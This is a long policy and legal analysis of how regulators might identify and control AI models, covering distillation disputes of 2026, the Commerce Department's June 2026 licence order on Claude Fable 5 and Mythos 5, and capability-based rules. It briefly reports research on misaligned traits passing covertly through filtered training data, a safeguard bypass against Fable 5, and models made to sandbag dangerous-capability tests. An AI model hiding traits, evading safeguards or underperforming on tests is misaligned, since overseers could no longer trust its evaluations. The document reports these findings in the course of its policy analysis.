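In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked this student model for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another version, earlier fine-tuning had made the teacher model malicious. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

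The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The reason lies in the weights. Suppose both start from the weights w, and the teacher's training has moved it a small distance to w + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the developer reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the first small step changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

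Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student moves towards the teacher or at least not away from it. With a different starting point there is no common w, and the argument fails.

Outputs can therefore carry some information about the weights when both models start from the same base. If a company trains the open-weight model Osprey on text from a rival's private fine-tuned version of Osprey, its model may acquire traits that no reader could find in the text. An official who screened the text for dangerous content would miss them. In the language-model experiments, though, the hidden traits were preferences and dispositions, not hard skills such as finding software vulnerabilities. This transfer should also mostly fail between an American closed model and a Chinese model that its developer pre-trained separately.

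### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models to "free-ride" on their capabilities, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, High-Flyer, immediately responded to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

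Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
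| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The article also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its open-weight model Kimi K3. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before publication.

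The evidence behind these claims varies. Anthropic said that request records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. These claims are specific, but only Anthropic and its partners can check the records. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect as a teacher for K3. Even if he is right, Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

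Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. This is technically possible. A provider can make its model slightly favour certain tokens, chosen by a secret key, and a student model trained on enough of its output picks up the same bias. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that someone with the key can detect this bias with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text is watermarked. If Bessent meant only that some Chinese models call themselves Claude, the evidence is weaker. Lambert attributes that habit to training on Claude's outputs, but a developer can also collect those outputs unintentionally from public web pages.

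DeepSeek had already partly answered such accusations in its R1 paper, which says the company did not intentionally include data generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of V3's pre-training. That statement is about a base model released in December 2024 and doesn't address accusations about later accounts.

### How much it explains

Anthropic argued that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and therefore does not prove that chip controls have failed. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Just Security, also attributes part of China's progress to distillation.

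Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. If the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all 400 billion tokens would take 7.7 × 10^22 operations, about 1 per cent of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 in the previous section. But the s1 result shows that such a percentage is a poor measure of the effect.

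A stronger reason for doubt is that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra also distils from other models, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A Chinese developer is therefore less likely to depend on any particular American model.

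DeepSeek's own comparison points the other way, since distillation beat reinforcement learning by 25 points. However, the student model was small, and DeepSeek had trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. The result shows that distillation can spread an existing ability with little compute, but it provides little evidence about how a company reaches the frontier.

A missed release in November 2026 gives some evidence of what happens when distillation becomes harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month, and that a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. But a delay of months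 is about what one would expect if distillation speeds up Chinese laboratories without being the source of their ability. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with their own data.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of output from American models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

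### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one that met the test of 10^26 operations and $100 million described earlier, or one produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

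This clause treated the student as a product of the teacher, whether or not the teacher's owner had given permission. It would even have covered a laboratory that made a cheap version of its own frontier model, if the laboratory spent enough.

R1's 32-billion-parameter student would have fallen just outside the clause, because its 3.5 × 10^24 operations cost about $4.8 million at $2 an hour for an H100. If the clause had counted only the training on the teacher's text, the cost would have been under $3,000. An official would also have had to decide whether the student's capabilities were "similar" to the teacher's. The student nearly matched R1 at competition mathematics, but a model of that size usually stores far fewer facts.

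The March 2026 amendment probably removed the clause, because it followed California's definition, which has no distillation test. Under that definition, the student model is an independent model below the threshold, however it got its abilities.

### Congress and the wrongful act

The main federal bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), focuses on the conduct of the person querying the model. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it in April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, coordination between accounts,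 or timing that matches another model's development schedule.

As introduced, the bill would have the State Department publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the President could block their property in the United States. These penalties apply to people and companies. The definition of an attack sets no test of the student model's size, compute or ability, so an attack can produce a useless student, and even a student almost as good as its teacher raises no issue if the teacher's owner agreed.

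Whether distillation counts as an attack therefore depends largely on the developer's terms of service. Kestrel's developer could allow a Spanish company to train on its outputs and forbid a Chinese one. If both sent the same prompts and trained identical students on the answers, only the Chinese company would have committed an attack. An American company that broke the same terms would escape the penalties, because the bill's "entities of concern" are all foreign. An American company could plausibly do this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

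Treating distillation as a wrongful act has an advantage over New York's approach, because nobody has to trace the teacher's influence through later models. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT's outputs to train a small tool for converting documents, uses the tool to produce a large set of clean text, and trains a new model on that text. He asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. An official applying New York's original clause might have had to answer that question, but one applying the House bill would only have to decide whether the first queries were lawful.

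The disadvantage is that the student model keeps the ability it gained. A court can order a thief to return a stolen painting, but distillation takes no file that could be returned. Congress could go further and treat every model produced by unlawful distillation as tainted, but it would be hard to limit how far the taint spreads to later models. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Lambert. If one of those Chinese models had been distilled from Claude without permission, an American company's model would derive indirectly from that unauthorized distillation.

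The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In June, Huizenga offered it as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have attached it to a larger bill. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports its aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A separate, milder bipartisan bill, described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have the government's standards institute help companies counter distillation campaigns.

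### Executive action and the Entity List

The White House makes much the same distinction as the House bill. On 23 April, Kratsios signed a memorandum that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. ASIS International summarises the memorandum as warning of products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and the memorandum did not call the student models copies. In July, Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation for making smaller and more efficient models, and condemned only large-scale covert distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models.

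No test of identity supports treating Kimi K3 as the same model as Fable, though public statements about "theft" and copying Fable have sometimes treated the student model as if it were the teacher. Nobody has alleged that Moonshot obtained Fable's weights, and Moonshot itself says K3 performs worse overall than Fable 5.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, defends the focus on conduct. He argues that the government can't enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it should use sanctions against industrial-scale fraud instead. He is persuasive on enforcement, but his approach means accepting that a patient competitor with accounts opened honestly, or one that learns from published answers, can lawfully acquire some of the same abilities.

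Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and IAPS had already recommended considering the Entity List and a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

A listing would also be poorly suited to stopping distillation, because it restricts the items a company may receive under the EAR, such as chips, while a distiller receives answers from a hosted model. Those answers would be covered only if they were themselves controlled technology or if hosted access counted as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that hosted access is an export because it makes distillation possible.

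## Remote use of a model and the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers had only hosted access to the models, and the department had never before treated such access as an export. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

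### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

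At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main sentence, which required a licence to export, reexport or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever located. The requirement included deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

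Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records the first failure at 9:59 pm, about three hours after a 90-minute deadline would have passed.

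A chip seller can ask where a shipment is going and later inspect the buyer's warehouse. The R Street Institute points out that a hosted model has no inventory or storage site to inspect, and that the provider mostly knows its users by an email address and an IP address. Neither address shows whether a user in Ohio is a citizen, a permanent resident or an engineer on a work visa. Under the letter, only the engineer was a foreign person.

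On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained controlled.

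Lutnick ended the requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

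### The powers that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick relied on for the order. Neither is 4E091, which some blogs have said was the basis, although that entry was still in the regulations in June.

One was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that an export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a "military-intelligence" body in certain countries, such as China or Russia, will get the item. The other was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

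Section 744.22 is about spies in a short list of countries, but the letter was broad enough to cover a dentist in Toronto. Commerce could argue that a Canadian account can serve a user in Beijing, just as a chip sold in Canada can be resold to China, and the fraudulent accounts in the distillation cases suggest as much. But that reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything a Chinese intelligence service might want, and Mayer Brown calls a requirement this broad on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has normally used is-informed letters for particular buyers, often those in China buying chips and chipmaking equipment.

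### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides agree that the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, the letter was a last resort. Lutnick mentioned only the risk from foreign military intelligence.

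Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company later repeated the exercise with several weaker models and got the same results, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

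Anthropic gave the more detailed account and named the models it tested. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare with its account. Some observers suspected the order was retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. The public evidence doesn't establish whether they were right.

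Neither account explains why the order covered Mythos 5. Bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5 would give its users cybersecurity abilities that Mythos users already had. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick may have been addressing both concerns in one letter.

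### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic described the relation between the models before it became legally relevant. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, calls them "two configurations of a new large language model" and says that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The models differed in their safeguards and in who could use them.

From 26 June, the same weights had two legal statuses. The table shows who needed a licence on 27 June, assuming, as Commerce did, that a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export.

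| User on 27 June 2026 | Licence for Mythos 5? | Licence for Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Ohio | No | No |
| French citizen on a work visa at a listed bank in New York | No | Yes |
| The same person at an unlisted bank | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's own French engineer in San Francisco | No | Yes |
| Unlisted company in Toronto | Yes | Yes |

The French banker in New York could freely use the version without cybersecurity safeguards, while the safer version still needed a licence. A difference in destination can explain why the same chip may need a licence for Malaysia and not for France, but here the person, place and employer were the same for both versions.

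A principle usually credited to Leibniz holds that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. The letter of 26 June therefore contradicts itself if "Mythos 5" and "Fable 5" are both names for the weights. On that reading, if Anthropic's French engineer had opened the weights file on 27 June, she would have opened both Mythos 5, which was allowed, and Fable 5, which was not, and nobody could tell from the file whether her access was allowed.

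The contradiction disappears if each name means the weights together with a particular set of safeguards, but that definition doesn't fit how either side acted when Anthropic then changed Fable 5's safeguards. Under it, the version with the new classifier was a new model that Lutnick had never named, and Anthropic could have released it without asking him, which neither side treated as possible.

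The names make most sense if they refer to products, just as "the New York to Boston train" refers to a service and not to particular carriages. On this reading, Fable 5 remains the same product when Anthropic replaces a classifier, and it is a different product from Mythos 5 even though both run on the same weights. The problem for Commerce is that this reading also fits the EAR worst, since a service is not a commodity, software or technology.

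Even Anthropic did not use the names consistently. It planned a version for biologists, with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards left in place. Its launch announcement calls that version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. If the programme had been running on 27 June, a listed laboratory would have had to decide which name applied to determine whether its French staff needed a licence.

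When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a question about hacking, Opus 4.8 writes the reply, so none of the text the user receives comes from the controlled weights. The user could have asked Opus 4.8 directly at any time during the 18 days, since the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. According to the system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks when its classifiers work. The case for controlling Fable 5 therefore depended on how often the classifiers fail.

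Naming the models had one clear advantage for an emergency order to a single company. Anthropic knew at once which services to turn off, and nobody had to add up training operations or agree on a benchmark.

### Later versions and other companies' models

The main sentence of Lutnick's letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" without a version number, but elsewhere in the letter, as the Harvard Law Review essay quotes it, he specified Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

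Without the number, the order would also have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had used since April. Anthropic evidently read the order more narrowly, because it said all its other models would stay available. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks. The narrow reading therefore exempted a model with nearly the same dangerous abilities from the requirement, although only a small group had access to it.

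The same question would have come up for later versions if the order had stayed in force. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it says meet or exceed Mythos 5 in its internal cybersecurity tests. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and according to notes published by dsebastien, both releases again paired two names with one underlying model. Under the numbered wording, a stronger model would have fallen outside the order because its version number was different. When Congress banned DeepSeek's AI from defence systems, it added the word "successor" to address this problem, but none of the published quotations from Lutnick's letters contains such a term.

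Anthropic would have been foolish to rename the models to avoid the order, because Lutnick could have sent another letter the same afternoon and the company was meeting his officials almost daily. Controlling a model by name works against one known company that wants to stay on good terms with the government, but a thief could simply rename the stolen file. An investigator who found the file would then have to compare weights to identify it.

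A rule that names a model also leaves out every rival model, however similar its abilities. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the bypass had got Fable 5 to do, and no letter restricted GPT-5.5. To treat both companies alike, a rule would have to describe the models it covers instead of naming them. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a group of temporary entries on the Commerce Control List for items that BIS wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. BIS used the series in January 2020 for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. But BIS would have to specify which technical features put a model in the entry, and it would face the same difficulties with compute and ability again.

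### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited his powers but did not explain how hosted use falls under them. His department's argument probably has three steps:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology subject to the EAR.
2. When Anthropic answers a prompt, it releases that technology to the user.
3. Anthropic therefore exports the model each time it answers a foreign user.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true.

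Commerce can reasonably argue that the weights are technology, as BIS did when it wrote 4E091. But the letter was about "models", and Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology is always technology for some item, and Lutnick did not say which item he meant. The EAR does list "models" among the forms technology can take, alongside blueprints and diagrams, but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, so its drafters could hardly have meant large language models.

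Commerce could instead treat the models as software, but it would then lose the part of its case that relies on the deemed-export rule. That rule excludes object code, so if a model counts as object code, letting a French engineer use it in Boston cannot be a deemed export, though sending it to Paris would still be an ordinary export.

The claim that an answer releases the model is much weaker. A release has to reveal technology or source code, but a user of Fable 5 sees only a reply and learns none of the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that access to a capability crosses the border while possession of the technology stays in the United States.

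BIS itself had taken this view for years in its advisory opinions on cloud services. Mayer Brown cites the opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on and which are all still on the bureau's website. The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign administrators who maintain a cloud provider's systems.

BIS wrote those opinions for specific companies and facts, and it can change its position. It could say that a model able to find software flaws by itself is nothing like the programs it considered in 2014. That would be a sensible reason to change the policy, but it wouldn't show that anything is released. A company that has relied on published guidance for 17 years could also fairly object to learning of the change at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, under threat of prosecution.

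The Harvard Law Review essay compares using a model remotely to having a program's object code. BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code as releasing the source code, even though the recipient can sometimes work out the source, slowly and imperfectly. A user of Fable 5 has even less to work with, since they don't have the program at all. The comparison works well for users inside the United States. It is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export whether or not anyone can recover the source. For them, the better argument is that Anthropic sends no part of the model in any form.

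Commerce might reply that hosted use is different because it makes distillation possible, but distillation produces different weights, and the order also covered people making ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe. The same argument would apply to far more than AI. A buyer can learn how to build a machine by taking it apart, but the EAR do not treat every sale of a machine as a release of its blueprints. In the 2025 rule, BIS itself relied on narrow interfaces to keep users from extracting the weights.

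Treating each answer as a release would create a further problem for Commerce. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic might plausibly have claimed the exclusion for published technology. Although nobody outside Anthropic and its hosts could get the weights, anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and an open subscription can count as publication. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had arguably published it to everyone before the letter arrived. Commerce could answer that subscribers received only replies, not the model, but that would mean no release had occurred. Mythos 5 does not raise the same difficulty, because only selected partners could use it.

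Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce official now at the Carnegie Endowment, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" in a post that Gizmodo quotes. An is-informed letter can require a licence for an export, but it can't turn something else into an export. If hosted use isn't an export, Anthropic could lawfully have continued serving users worldwide, provided it kept the weights from foreign staff and foreign servers. Commerce clearly thought the letter did restrict hosted use, since Lutnick wrote on 26 June about letting partners "access" Mythos 5. Because a violation might lead to prison, few companies would defy that reading to test it.

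### Outputs, sanctions and a bill in Congress

Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer. The EAR already control some technology for developing intrusion software. If a model gives a foreign user information of that kind, the provider has sent technology abroad, whether or not remote use also counts as releasing the weights. BIS's cloud opinions are compatible with this theory because they apply only where the user receives no controlled technology.

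The argument that some of a model's outputs are themselves controlled is the most convincing one available to the government, but it supports a much smaller order. It would cover an answer about building an exploit but not one about cooking. It would also cover the same answer from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, with no letter needed, because the control would depend on the answer's content and not on which model wrote it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick named the models and identified no controlled outputs. Rozenshtein says that to justify blocking all foreign use in advance, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

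Commerce could perhaps have asked the Treasury to act instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers exports and many other kinds of transactions, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that neither department had a power that clearly fitted the order.

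In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. The bill is fair evidence of what the House believed, but courts are cautious about using a bill that hasn't become law to interpret an older statute, and legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has. The advisory opinions are better evidence because in them BIS was interpreting its own rules.

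### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American startup, was building Fable 5 into software that drafts legal documents and manages cases. It lost access to the model, and on 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company employs developers who work from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no export classification covers access to a hosted model.

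The point about classifications is probably weaker, since an is-informed letter can cover an item that is not on the control list. Legion's claim about the limits of the statute is stronger, and a court is more likely to hear it because BIS is exempt from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. Legion could not rely on the exclusion of object code from deemed exports, because its developers were in Canada. It would have had to show that Anthropic exported nothing when it answered them.

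A week after the complaint, Lutnick withdrew the requirement, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that a defendant usually can't end a case by voluntarily stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to resume, and Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the requirement.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried the department, whether the department had tested them all to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. Spencer Fane notes that even the letter of 30 June set no criteria for imposing the requirement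 again and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

They also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, addressed part of this at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That answer is reasonable for § 744.22 but less convincing for § 4817, where Commerce's power extends to technologies that an interagency process has identified as emerging.

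Kessler would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the centre's findings are hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless officials had evidence they have not published.

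### After the order

Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the executive order of 2 June. Spencer Fane argues that the Anthropic episode made the voluntary process coercive in practice, and OpenAI's conduct supports this. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No one has reported that OpenAI received an is-informed letter.

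Anthropic continued to limit who could use the less restricted version of its models. To use Mythos 5.2, organisations generally have to pass one of the company's two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and for the life sciences, though Enterprise customers can also use it through a separate security product. These limits are a condition of sale, so Anthropic doesn't need to settle whether a model's answer is an export.

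BIS's November rule on remote access controls chips. In that rule, BIS did not adopt the theory that a foreign user receives a model by sending it a prompt.

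## Proposals to regulate something other than the weights

Some lawyers and officials think AI rules should attach legal duties to what a model can do, the company that builds it, the service people use, the model's lineage, or the chips it depends on, rather than to a file of weights.

### Measured ability

An ability rule would control any model that passes a test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system, regardless of which model it was derived from or how much compute was used to train it. Charlie Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Testing ability directly removes the first proxy. The rule would cover a distilled student model that had learned to write exploits, but not a copy of Kestrel whose weights had been rounded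 so crudely that it produced only gibberish.

California's legislature tried a version of this in SB 1047. The text that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The final text dropped the ability clause, which was meant to cover capable models that were cheap to train, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million to avoid covering cheap, ordinary ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he asked whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

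A rule based on what a model can do requires someone to test the model. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers may not learn the result. Iris Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a published scale of AI hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with independent examiners inside the companies.

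A published scale would address a common complaint about current practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June order on Anthropic's models for relying on no formal testing or agreed threshold. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. The White House framework finalised that month covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define state of the art, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework also leaves out open-weight models, though a rule based only on capabilities would have no reason to exclude them.

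Even a good test measures a model together with the tools and instructions it is given. In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real faults in software projects to fix. With the same weights, it fixed 1.3 per cent when it received relevant code and had to answer in one go, and 12.5 per cent when it could search files, edit them and run the program. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed additions of this kind in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), and found that most improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

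A capability threshold is awkward for a licensing system because better prompting can push a model over it after export. Suppose a model called Kestrel falls short of the threshold in May, and its developer lawfully sends the weights to Norway. If a hobbyist publishes a better way of prompting Kestrel in August that lifts it over the threshold, the copy in Norway becomes a controlled item even though the file hasn't changed. A chip's rated speed, by contrast, doesn't depend on the programs its customers write.

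An ability rule causes timing problems inside the laboratory too. A French engineer in San Francisco may handle Kestrel's weights every day during training. If a test in the twelfth week finds a dangerous ability, the developer may already have been making unlicensed deemed exports to her, and nobody can say when they began. The rule also gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities. Developers who do test can arrange a poor result. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues made models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores.

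The best reply is to use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggested, and to provisionally control the weights of any model above the threshold until its test results come in. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing to test, though it might still gain by testing badly. The drawbacks are that some harmless models would be controlled for weeks and that efficient models below the threshold would not be tested.

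### The developer

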